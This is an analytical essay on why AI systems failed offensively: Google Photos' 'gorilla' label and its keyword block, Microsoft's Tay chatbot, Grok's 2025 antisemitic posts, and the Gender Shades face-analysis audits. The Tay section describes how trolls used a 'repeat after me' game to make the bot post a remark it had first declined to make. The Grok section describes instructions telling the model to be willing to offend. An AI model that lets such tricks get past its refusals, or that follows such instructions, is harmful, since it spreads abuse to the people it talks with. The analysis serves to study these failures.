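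Eight years after the incident, two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that Google had put too few photos of Black people in the training data, so the system confused darker-skinned people with gorillas. They also said the company had missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

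This is the strongest evidence for the data claim in the Google case, since both sources had worked on the system. But they spoke anonymously, and the article does not give the number of photos or report whether anyone retrained the network on a fuller collection to see if the error disappeared. Engineers who find few dark-skinned people in a dataset after such a failure will naturally suspect that the shortage caused it. They may be right, but the shortage would have been there even if something else had caused the error.

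Some later coverage overstated the evidence for the training data explanation. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* attributes that explanation to Google, but the company's spokesman, Michael Marconi, had told The New York Times only that Google had since improved its technology, in part by "diversifying our image datasets".

However, Zunger wrote in a later essay that the training data had included a wide range of people of all races. Alciné remembers public figures of colour defending Google on similar grounds, and replies that collecting enough data to satisfy a company's internal checks does not stop old assumptions from recurring. These statements could all be true, because a collection can include people of every race and still have too few pictures of one group, or too few taken in dim light. Neither Zunger nor the former employees supplied the count of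 images by skin tone and lighting that would be needed to settle the matter.

In the WNYC programme, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argued that to avoid offensive mistakes, a machine would need people to explain what was wrong with them, using thousands or millions of examples. More photos of Black people would not provide those explanations. When asked whether companies should use such systems at all, he said this was their choice and they would have to deal with the mistakes.

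### What the case shows about the team and the testers

Within days, commentators linked the error to the makeup of Google's workforce. USA Today reported that 60% of the company's employees were white, 31% Asian, 3% Latino and 2% Black, and that seven in ten were men. It quoted Charles Pulliam-Moore, a reporter at Fusion, who suggested such things might happen less often if technology companies hired more engineers of colour. Joelle Emerson, whose firm advises companies on diversity, called the incident evidence that a lack of diversity affects how companies design products.

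The figures cover all of Google, so they do not show who worked on Photos, who chose the training images or who tried the app before its release. The Photos team probably had few Black members, given the company-wide figures, but it is unclear whether a different team would have chosen other images. Rosenberg's engineers took their pictures from the web, and a more diverse team in a hurry might have done the same.

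Alciné made a narrower claim in HuffPost's *Google Apologizes For Tagging Photos Of Black People As 'Gorillas'* (2015). He said a diverse quality-assurance team could have caught the error if its members had tested the app on themselves, and a diverse focus group could have too. This tester claim requires only that somebody test the app before release on photos that trigger the error.

The former employees support part of this explanation. They complained about the number of testers, not their race, but in a workforce that was 2% Black, a small random group of testers would probably have included too few Black people to find a rare fault. More testers, more Black testers or a varied collection of photos of Black people could each have helped, but the former employees' statement cannot show which would have been enough.

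### How Google's block worked, and how it grew

Removing a label has the same effect as setting its confidence threshold above the highest possible score. The app can no longer apply the label to a person, whatever caused the original error, but it also cannot apply it to a gorilla.

For Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters uploaded 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It could still find baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans. Searches for capuchin and colobus monkeys worked if the user left out the word "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked "gorilla" after the 2015 incident and now also blocked the other three words.

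The pattern shows that the block applied to particular words, because a network that could not tell apes from people would be unlikely to do well on orangutans and gibbons while failing completely on chimpanzees. Wired also uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two conservation and rescue organisations. Some came up in searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", so the app was still labelling the pictures but leaving out the animal.

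Wired's reporters also tested the app's searches for people, using more than 10,000 images from facial-recognition research. A search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope. "Black woman" and similar phrases returned black-and-white photographs, sorted correctly by gender but not by race. Only "afro" and "African" seemed to select darker-skinned people, with mixed results. We can learn little from this test about whether Google had improved its recognition of dark-skinned faces, because a search that does not filter by race cannot be used to compare error rates between races.

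Five years later, The New York Times tested four companies' photo apps with 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple Photos also found other animals but missed most primates. Its only results for "gorilla" were pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps recognised lemurs, which are more distantly related to humans than apes are. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals. Amazon Photos returned a range of primates in a search for gorillas and was just as imprecise about other animals.

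Google's block seems to have grown between the two tests, since baboons and orangutans had disappeared from the results. In 2018 the company had confirmed a block on four words. Marconi later said that Google had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". With only 44 images, a missing orangutan might have been an ordinary failure of recognition, but the company's statement makes that unlikely.

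Apple declined to comment, so its reasons can only be inferred. Its search already had the gap in 2019. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) reports that a search for "gorilla" returned nothing, even though the library searched contained photos of gorillas. That October, an iPhone user wrote on Apple's support forum, in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), that monkeys appeared under "animals" but not under "monkey". If the user was right, Apple's software recognised the pictures as animals and failed only at the more specific word.

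### For and against the block

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, joined the company after the incident and worked with the Photos team. She told The New York Times that she had favoured removing the label, "at least for a while". She argued that few people need to search for gorillas and a failed search does them little harm, whereas a wrong label repeats an old racist insult. She added that because billions of people use Google's services, even a glitch that affects one user in a billion will be noticed.

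A calculation supports her on this point. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, puts the number of files in Google Photos in the trillions. If one trillion of these were pictures of people and the app gave an insulting label to one in a billion, 1,000 pictures would still have insulting labels. Better training data could greatly reduce the error rate and still leave some of these errors, whereas removing the label eliminates them immediately.

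Vicente Ordóñez, a professor at Rice University who studies computer vision, asked how people could trust the software in other situations if companies did not solve such problems. The same technology can help to steer cars or find suspects, and deleting a label does not help a car recognise a pedestrian. Ordóñez also suspected that Google and Apple could by then distinguish primates from people but were unwilling to risk their reputations on it.

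Google's own products gave some support to that suspicion. When the Times's reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with a photo, it did not name the animal but displayed pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. This suggests the software could recognise gorillas, but it does not show how often the software would mistake a person for one, which is the error Google feared.

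Since 2015, the block has also prevented users from seeing whether the app confuses Black people with apes, a drawback that neither Mitchell nor Ordóñez mentions. If Google has added thousands of photos of dark-skinned people to its training data, the app's albums will look the same whether or not this fixed the error. Outsiders have therefore lost the most direct way to test the claim about training data on the product that made it famous. Alciné told the Times that he would never have faith in this kind of AI again.

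### Photo search in 2025 and 2026

Google and Apple have since changed how people search their photos. Google now offers Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models to answer questions in ordinary language. Google's help page, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, still calls it experimental. According to MacRumors, Apple's search began to accept descriptions such as "Dad smiling" in iOS 18. A system that accepts any description has no fixed list of labels, so its developers may have to block words in people's requests instead of deleting a category. The system can still match a person with an insulting word, a risk that researchers have examined by offering animal labels to a model called CLIP.

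It is unclear whether the old block survives in these systems. In June 2026 Shah reported complaints that Ask Photos often struggled to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The block could be the cause, but users had similar trouble finding text in their photos, and Google's original response to complaints about the feature was about its speed and quality in general. Since March 2026 users have been able to switch back to the classic search.

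Google seems to have continued blocking search terms. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user whose searches for "weed", "cannabis" and "marijuana" failed in both Ask Photos and the classic search, while "hemp" brought up the same kind of picture. Wired had found the same weakness in 2018, when searching for "capuchin" worked but "monkey" did not.

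### Similar failures at Flickr, Facebook and Nest

Flickr, the photo-sharing site, had a similar problem before Google did. In May 2015, its new automatic tagging system labeled pictures of Black people "ape" and "animal" and pictures of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym", according to The Guardian. USA Today reports that Flickr tagged both a Black man and a white woman as apes. Under-representation of Black people in the training data cannot explain the white woman's tag, so some of these errors must have had another cause. The concentration camp tags were also deeply offensive, though they were not about anyone's race.

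The Flickr case also weakens the defence that nobody at Google could have foreseen the insult, because the press had reported almost exactly this error a month before Alciné's tweet. Any employee who read those reports, whatever their background, could have searched for "ape" or "gorilla" in a collection of photos of Black people.

In September 2021 Facebook apologised for an automatic prompt that asked viewers of a video featuring Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. The company switched off the feature that produced the prompt. This first remedy was much like Google's, although Facebook removed a whole feature rather than just a word.

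The most informative parallel is a Nest home-security camera that Google was testing some years after 2015, which used AI to tell familiar visitors from strangers. A person who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times that the camera mistook some Black people for animals, and that Google rushed to fix this before users had the product. The account comes from one anonymous source and gives no details of the data or the testers. If the account is accurate, internal testing can catch this kind of fault, as the tester claim requires, but Google's experience with Photos had not prevented the fault from recurring in another product. Google was still looking for more varied faces in 2019, when its contractors paid people for face scans.

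### What a single case can prove about cause

The incident shows that a large company could release an app that made this mistake, and that its checks before the release did not prevent it. The list of labels was, beyond reasonable doubt, one cause, because the app could call people "gorillas" only if the word was on the list. Google stopped the insult by removing the word, but that fix is not evidence about the training data.

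Google's engineers could have tested the data claim by retraining the network with more photos of dark-skinned people and running it on Alciné's pictures again. The 80 mislabelled pictures can't replace that experiment because they show the same woman at the same concert, so whatever went wrong with one probably went wrong with the rest.

Inspecting the training data directly can make a causal explanation much more convincing, even without retraining the system. In 2017 Deborah Raji was working at Clarifai, a New York company that built image-recognition software. Metz describes how the company trained a pornography filter on pornographic images and harmless stock photos. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography, and the system was learning to treat Black people as a sign of pornography. The skew in that data predicts this specific error, whereas a general shortage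 of Black faces in Google's training data would predict more mistakes about Black people but not the label "gorilla".

The Clarifai case also offers some support for the claim about homogeneous teams. According to Metz, the problem was obvious to Raji, who is Black, but the mostly white and male colleagues who had chosen the data had not noticed it. But this is one person's experience, and a white colleague who examined the same data closely might have noticed too.

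Even with complete records from Google, investigators might not find a single cause. Suppose that more photos of Black people, a higher threshold for "gorilla" or ten more Black testers would each have prevented the incident. Then all three omissions caused it, and evidence for one would not rule out the others. To decide what to change, a company would need to know how many failures each measure prevents and what it costs, which requires results from many systems and groups of users.

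## Case report: Microsoft's chatbot Tay

The Google Photos case concerns one wrong label on pictures of two people. Tay's failure is harder to diagnose, because the chatbot posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours and the offensive ones arose in more than one way.

### The first day and the accidental return

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. It gave the chatbot the persona of a young American woman and designed it to entertain people aged 18 to 24. Tay played games, told jokes and captioned photos that users sent. Some of its remarks were rude even when hostile users had not provoked them. *Clippy's Back* (Bass, 2016) reports that Tay captioned a selfie of Lili Cheng, the 51-year-old head of the lab that developed it, "cougar in the room". Cheng had predicted before the trouble began that "Tay is going to offend somebody."

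Within hours, users found ways to make Tay post racist messages, and members of the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared instructions. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reproduces four tweets with their times. At 8:32 pm on 23 March, Tay called humans "super cool". At 8:59 the next morning it claimed to hate everybody, and by 11:45 it had attacked feminists and praised Hitler. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from the first of these messages to the second in minutes, but their timestamps are more than 12 hours apart. The four tweets also can't show a gradual change of character, because Tay sent them to different people and was posting about 100 tweets a minute.

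Microsoft then took Tay offline. ThinkProgress' *Microsoft’s lovable teen chatbot turned racist troll proves how badly Silicon Valley* (2016) reported that the company had deleted nearly all of the day's tweets. That seems wrong, since *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) puts the account's total at about 93,000 tweets at the end of April. VentureBeat's *Microsoft’s conversational AI has come a long way since Tay* says, more plausibly, that moderators deleted most of the offensive ones.

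On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck telling users over and over that they were too fast and should rest. These tweets reached many of its roughly 213,000 followers before Microsoft shut it down again. The company was opening its annual developer conference that day, with chatbots as the main theme. Microsoft had planned to bring Tay back once the chatbot was safe, but released a successor called Zo in December instead.

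### What Microsoft disclosed about the design

Microsoft gave only an outline of how it built Tay. On launch day it said it had used material from "mining relevant public data" and from a staff that included improvisational comedians, according to *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016). It had removed personal details from the data, and Tay's website said the developers had also cleaned and filtered it. Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) criticises Microsoft for identifying the training material only as "public data". Outsiders therefore cannot count how many abusive messages the material contained or tell whom they abused.

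Neff and Nagy trace Tay's technology to XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, which ranked possible replies from a database of stored conversations. XiaoIce's developers assumed that people's conversations repeat themselves, and claimed that the stored exchanges covered 51% of common human conversations. Neff and Nagy say that Tay could store and rank replies in the same way, but their technical source is an article about XiaoIce by the head of its development team, so it is less certain how much of this technology Tay inherited.

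If Tay did work this way, the claim about biased data has to be stated differently for Tay than for photos. A chatbot that retrieves stored replies can insult a group that appears very often in its data if many of the messages about that group are insulting. Suppose the database holds 10,000 exchanges about one religious group, and 4,000 of them contain abuse. Collecting another 10,000 from the same websites would add about 4,000 more abusive ones. A dataset with equal numbers of messages about every group could have the same problem, because under-representation is not the cause.

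Tay had some safeguards. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had filters for vulgarity (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*). It also had prepared answers for some sensitive subjects. New America gives the example of Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. ThinkProgress therefore overstated this when it wrote that Microsoft had built in no filters or canned responses against taunts about Hitler, Black people or women, although the safeguards clearly did not cover enough.

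### Where the offensive posts came from

Tay could have repeated an offensive post that a user dictated, taken it from the data it had at launch, or picked it up from other users during the day. Each origin would leave different traces.

| Origin | Where the wording appeared earlier | Earliest time Tay could post it | Reply from a copy of Tay saved at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | In the same user's message | At once | The same, given the same command |
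| Data at launch | In text written before 23 March | At once | The same or similar |
| Learning from users | In other people's messages to Tay | After those messages | Different |

Dictation is the best documented way that users got Tay to post offensive remarks. In a "repeat after me" game, Tay posted whatever the user wrote next. BuzzFeed News reported on one user who tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues, so the user used the game to make it repeat the remark. The episode suggests that Microsoft had blocked some subjects in ordinary conversation without checking the text Tay repeated in the game. A screenshot of the last message alone would make the remark look like Tay had generated it unprompted.

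Nobody knows what share of the offensive posts came from this game. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, says they "almost always" did, based on tens of thousands of tweets that its author examined. But the author published only a small, non-random sample and gave no count. The post also quotes The Verge's more cautious finding, from a search through Tay's tweets, that "many" of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

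The blog also relays an explanation by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. Thomas concluded from Tay's behaviour that Microsoft had used ALICE, a free library of hand-written rules for chatbots, or something like it. Each rule pairs a pattern in the user's message with a response, and one rule in such a library makes the program repeat whatever follows a certain phrase. In his view, Microsoft's engineers added rules against trolls but forgot to remove one that trolls could use. That would be a fault in ordinary software testing and would not involve training data. However, Thomas did not have Microsoft's code, and even if he is right about the game, his explanation does little to account for the rest of Tay's posts.

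Tay wrote some offensive posts that users had not dictated. VentureBeat lists several, including insults to feminists and to the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), a reporter describes remarking to Tay on launch day that it had failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music or Taylor Swift's. Tay replied with a sentence about Swift and rape, though the reporter had done little to provoke it.

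Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity in *TayAndYou*, argued that such material had been in the training data from the start. Merity compared Tay's posts with older tweets and found that one witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. According to Merity, most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, were "almost exact repeats from the past". Such a close match is strong evidence that a particular post was copied, because Tay is unlikely to have composed the same sentence independently. But Merity does not say how many posts were checked or how many matched, and examined the most talked-about replies, which may not be typical. A user could also have copied an old tweet and dictated it to Tay.

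The cannabis posts slightly support Merity's view. Vanian's launch-day article, published on the afternoon of 23 March, already included an exchange in which Tay said it liked marijuana. Trolls therefore need not have taught Tay to write the similar tweets it posted a week later, although the material may have come from the comedians rather than the public data. MIT Technology Review stated as fact that the training set had been full of nasty tweets, but it did so one day after the launch and gave no source.

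A chatbot can give an offensive reply even when the data behind it is harmless. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. People could have written the same four words about a film or a rumour. A program that matches replies to the form of a question, without any information about the Holocaust, could turn those words into Holocaust denial. New America makes a similar point about Tay's lack of historical knowledge.

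The photo captions could go wrong in the same way. Tay circled a face in a picture and added a phrase, which Smerity says came from a small set. On a photo of Hitler, it wrote "swag alert". That phrase is harmless on most pictures, just as "gorilla" is harmless on a photo of a gorilla, so removing every racist message from Tay's data would not have prevented the caption.

The evidence that Tay learned from its users is the weakest, although the popular story that Twitter taught it to be racist in a day depends on such learning. Before the release, Kati London of Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay became smarter the more people talked to it. A later Microsoft programme for a public event said trolls had corrupted Tay's "learning capabilities". These statements carry some weight because they come from the company, but neither explains what Tay stored or when it used that information. Remembering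 a person's favourite band for chats with that person is also a kind of learning, but it would not spread abuse to anyone else.

Rivas and colleagues go further and say that Tay added dictated phrases to its vocabulary and retrained its model on each new conversation. They cite Neff and Nagy for the retraining, but Neff and Nagy write that Tay could store and rank conversations, not that it retrained itself after each one. To show that Tay spread what it learned, someone would have to find a phrase that one user taught it and it later used, unprompted, with a different user. Merity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no learning after its release.

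Microsoft could have answered this by asking two saved copies of Tay the same thousand questions, one copy from the morning of the launch and one from the shutdown. If the later copy gave more offensive answers, learning from users would be the likely cause. If both copies were equally offensive, Merity would be right about the data.

### An attack or a bad design

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, gave the company's explanation on 25 March in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and admitted that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not name the vulnerability, which could have been the repetition game or a flaw in how Tay learned.

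Lee also wrote that the developers had prepared for many types of abuse, added a lot of filtering and carried out extensive studies with "diverse user groups". They had tested Tay under many conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". The apology gives no details of who the users in the studies were or what instructions they received. If they were asked to chat with Tay and report whether they enjoyed it, even a very diverse group could have missed the fault.

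One tester who typed the command followed by a slur would have found the fault in seconds, whereas an insulting photo label that appears once in a thousand pictures is harder to find. The team therefore needed someone to try to make Tay misbehave, and then to recognise that strangers on Twitter would do the same, rather than more testers or testers from any particular group. Cheng came close to conceding this when telling Bass that the team had probably been "overfocused" on technical challenges when much of the challenge was social.

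Tay used expletives about Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had been a target of the online harassment campaign known as Gamergate. Quinn replied that designers in 2016 had failed if they did not ask how their product could hurt someone. Caroline Sinders, a designer and researcher of online harassment, argued that if people can teach a bot to be racist, that is a design flaw and its makers are responsible for it. Twitter had a long history of harassment, especially of women, so Sinders considered releasing Tay there part of the bad design.

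Lee's and Sinders's explanations of what happened are compatible. A burglar causes a burglary even if the owner left the door open, and a shopkeeper on a street with frequent burglaries has more reason to lock up. People disagreed about who was responsible. Alex Champandard, who worked on AI for creative uses, objected that nobody blames Photoshop for the images people make with it, and feared that blaming bot makers would halt progress. Joanna Bryson replied in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that Photoshop is a tool with which users make their own works, whereas Tay was a single work that Microsoft made and invited many people to talk to. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots and 4% of buyers had built abusive ones, those buyers would have been to blame.

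The repetition game slightly weakens Bryson's distinction, because its users chose Tay's exact words, as they would with a word processor. But Microsoft published those words under Tay's name to Tay's followers, and it could have decided not to. Bryson also thought Microsoft should have known better, because Tay fell short of the established standard for Twitter bots. She still praised the company for taking full responsibility instead of blaming only the attackers.

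### Who built and tested Tay

ThinkProgress, a news site, concluded within days that Tay's failure showed how badly Silicon Valley needed diversity. It reported that women made up 27% of Microsoft's staff worldwide and held 17% of its technical jobs, and that Black and Latino people together made up just over 6% of its executives. Like the Google figures, these cover the whole company, and the article gives no information about the people who built Tay.

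Unlike most versions of the claim about Microsoft's team, the ThinkProgress version proposes a mechanism. Women, people of colour and LGBT people suffer a disproportionate share of online harassment, so a team with few of them may not think to prepare for it. ThinkProgress cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that 40% of internet users had experienced harassment and 73% had seen it happen to someone else. But these figures also count against the mechanism. If 40% of the people in Microsoft's pool of engineers had been harassed, a team of ten chosen at random would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them, so ignorance that harassment exists is an unlikely explanation. Severe and organised harassment of the kind Quinn suffered is much rarer, however, and a team might well have had no experience of it.

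Little public information exists about who made Tay. Cheng directed the Future Social Experience (FUSE) lab, as a profile on Microsoft's website confirms. Microsoft developed Tay in that lab, and the Bing search team took part. London spoke for the project as a researcher. Microsoft mentioned the comedians without naming them. Judging how homogeneous the team was would require a list of the engineers who chose the data and wrote the filters.

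Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng*, a profile on a website about women in interaction design, draws the opposite lesson to ThinkProgress. It presents Tay as proof that AI data can be biased "even when the development and design is led by a woman of color". This refutes the idea that diverse leadership is enough to prevent such failures, but leaves open whether more diversity would make them less likely, because one director may not review individual rules or datasets, and the rest of the team could still have been homogeneous. Cheng herself concluded that developers must give more thought to the people who use bots.

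Later accounts also associate Diana Kelley, a cybersecurity executive at Microsoft, with the diversity lesson. G5 Cyber Security's *Minimizing Automation Bias in Machine Learning* summarises an interview at a 2019 conference in which Kelley called for more diversity in machine-learning teams and datasets, and warned that developers who do not understand their data may automate a bias. This advice was about machine learning in general. In July of that year, Kelley said the Tay incident had expanded the team's knowledge and given it a kind of diversity "through learning". On that view, a failure can give engineers some of the experience they lack without a change of personnel. Neither comment described an investigation into the causes of the Tay incident.

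### How users saw Tay, and why XiaoIce fared better

Neff and Nagy studied how people interpreted the Tay incident. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 with one of three hashtags about Tay. Both researchers read the tweets for recurring themes and then compared their interpretations.

Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions to Tay. Some users saw it as a victim, either a naive program that bad people had corrupted or a mirror of an ugly society. One compared Twitter to the village that raises a child. Other users saw Tay as a threat and brought up killer machines from science fiction, such as those in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy find neither view satisfying, because the first group treats technology as neutral until people spoil it and the second sees people as having hardly any control. They propose the term "symbiotic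 agency" for actions that arise from a program and its users together.

The study cannot establish where the offensive posts came from, and Neff and Nagy say they did not aim to explain why Tay became antisocial. It also does not report how many of the 1,000 tweets fell under each theme. But it helps explain why the story of a corrupted innocent spread so easily. People were already treating Tay as a young person with a character, so they could believe that trolls had radicalised it, which few would have said of a search engine.

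The comparison with XiaoIce is more relevant to the cause of Tay's behavior. XiaoIce had tens of millions of users in China, who had long chats with it, often about personal troubles. Neff and Nagy write that the same code became a "racist sociopath" among American internet users but was by all accounts better behaved on less public Chinese networks. BuzzFeed News adds that Microsoft had released a similar bot in Japan without any comparable incident.

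If the code really was the same, the comparison shows that the code alone was not enough to produce Tay's behaviour. It cannot identify what else was needed, because almost everything else differed too:

- The two chatbots learned from different text in different languages.
- XiaoIce's developers had had about 18 months to correct its faults in public use.
- XiaoIce's users mostly talked to it in private, where a prank has no audience.
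- Speech in China is subject to stricter controls, as New America notes, which could affect both the data and what users dared to type.

An offensive reply in a private chat is also less likely to reach the press, so XiaoIce may have produced some that nobody reported. The phrase "by all accounts" is weaker evidence than a count of offensive replies would be.

Tay ran on Kik and GroupMe at the same time as on Twitter, with the same persona and language and presumably the same data. Microsoft could have isolated the effect of the platform and its users far better by comparing Tay's replies on the three services than by comparing countries. Cheng seems to have accepted that the setting mattered, since she said in a later interview, VentureBeat's *How Microsoft plans to find you the best bots*, that Microsoft would first try out such bots "in a more private way".

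Rivas and colleagues suggest that Tay might have succeeded on a better-moderated site, such as the programming forum Stack Overflow, or on Twitter after its 2018 measures against abuse. They also report Twitter's finding that fewer than 1% of accounts attracted most complaints of abuse. That finding is a reason for caution about their suggestion, because it shows how few hostile users it takes to make a public chatbot go wrong. A site with a tenth as many hostile users would still have had enough to discover the repetition game.

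### Grok in July 2025

A later chatbot's failure looked much the same. In July 2025 Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and explained that an update, active for 16 hours (as long as Tay's first run), had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts.

Grok worked differently. It used a large language model, a neural network that composes new text, and xAI's developers placed written instructions before each user's message. The update had brought back old instructions. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered. When a discussion was already hateful, Grok continued in the same tone. Nobody had to dictate the words, and Grok did not need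 to learn anything permanent from its users, because the earlier posts were part of the input for each reply.

xAI also described how it had found the cause. Its engineers ran experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies. This is the kind of test that Microsoft could have run on saved copies of Tay, and it makes xAI's account more informative than Lee's, even though xAI chose what to publish.

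The experiments do not rule out Grok's training data as a cause, however. xAI called the fault independent of the underlying language model, which is true in the sense that the update did not alter the model. But a model can only write fluent antisemitic posts on request if it has learned from text that contains such ideas. The instructions determined whether Grok used that material. Changing either the data or the instructions could have prevented the posts, and xAI tested the instructions, which were easier to change. The team also played a different role than in the Tay case, because somebody at xAI wrote down that Grok should be willing to offend, whereas Microsoft's engineers had overlooked a danger.

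### Biased data, a homogeneous team or misuse

Misuse is the best-supported explanation for the posts that users dictated to Tay, which probably include many of the worst. This misuse was possible only because of a design fault that a hostile tester could have found before the release. Biased data is a reasonable explanation for some of the other offensive posts, given Merity's near-copies, but the bias would consist of abusive content rather than missing groups. Tay is therefore the wrong case to cite as evidence of the harm of under-representation. There is no direct evidence that the team was homogeneous, let alone that its make-up caused the failure.

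Each possible remedy would have prevented different posts. Without the repetition game, users could not have dictated antisemitic slogans so easily, but Tay would still have written its post about Taylor Swift and rape. Cleaner training data might have prevented that post, but not the dictated slogans. A filter on Tay's output could have blocked slurs from either source, but probably not "It was made up" or "swag alert", because every word in them is harmless. To prevent those replies, Microsoft would have had to make Tay avoid certain questions and pictures, or have a person check its replies, which was impossible at 100 tweets a minute.

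A more diverse team could have helped only by making one of these changes or by keeping Tay off Twitter. Quinn's reaction makes it plausible that someone with experience of organised harassment would have pressed for them. But Cheng expected Tay to offend people and Microsoft released it anyway, so besides foresight, somebody needed the authority and a strong enough reason to delay the launch.

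## Audits of released systems

Unlike Alciné's screenshot or Tay's tweets, an audit can show how often a system fails for one group compared with another, because the auditor chooses the inputs and knows the right answers in advance.

### How an audit works

The auditor assembles a test set in which every example has a known correct answer and belongs to a known group. The auditor then runs each example through the system with the same settings and counts the errors for each group separately. This does not require access to the code or the training data, so outsiders can audit any product that a company lets them use.

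The precision of an audit depends on how many people it includes from each group. For a group with error rate *e* and *n* examples, the margin of error at the 95% level is roughly 1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). If a system fails on 20% of a group, a test with 25 of its members has a margin of error of 16 percentage points, and a test with 400 has a margin of 4. A test set that mirrors the population may therefore include too few members of a minority to measure their error rate precisely.

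### Gender Shades

In 2017 the common test sets for face-analysis software had this weakness. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined two of them and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. (Gebru is the researcher who later disagreed with LeCun about PULSE.)

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments included many women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped the six types into "lighter" and "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, including Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage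 of each group that the programs got wrong.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Chance cannot explain gaps of this size in groups this large, about 270 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. The older test sets would have hidden much of the problem. In one of them, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error on that mix of people would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

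Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the errors, because camera settings often favour light skin and the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp, consistently lit and included people of both skin types. The programs still misclassified between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's program made no other mistakes. The results for Face++ also count against the camera explanation. It did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so dark skin alone did not make a portrait unreadable.

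Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. They could not check this because none of the companies had disclosed that data. The classification threshold is another possible cause. Face++ misclassified a third of the darker-skinned women and hardly any of the darker-skinned men, so it labelled darker faces "male" far too often. A different threshold would have classified more of these women correctly but fewer of the men, without any new training data. The companies had fixed the threshold and did not let customers change it.

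### What the companies changed

The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within 190 days of receiving the results. Buolamwini then repeated the test with Deborah Raji, who had noticed the skewed pornography filter at Clarifai. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that by August 2018 the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

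Both tests used the same portraits, so a lack of detail in the pictures cannot have caused most of the errors in 2017. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the gap came mainly from bias or variance, which developers can reduce, rather than from noise.

It is less clear what the developers did. IBM stated that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they’re trained on", and Microsoft made a similar statement, so both probably added more varied faces to their training data. But the companies did not publish their new datasets or say what else they had changed. A larger network or a different cut-off could also have contributed, so the follow-up supports the claim about training data but does not isolate the data's effect.

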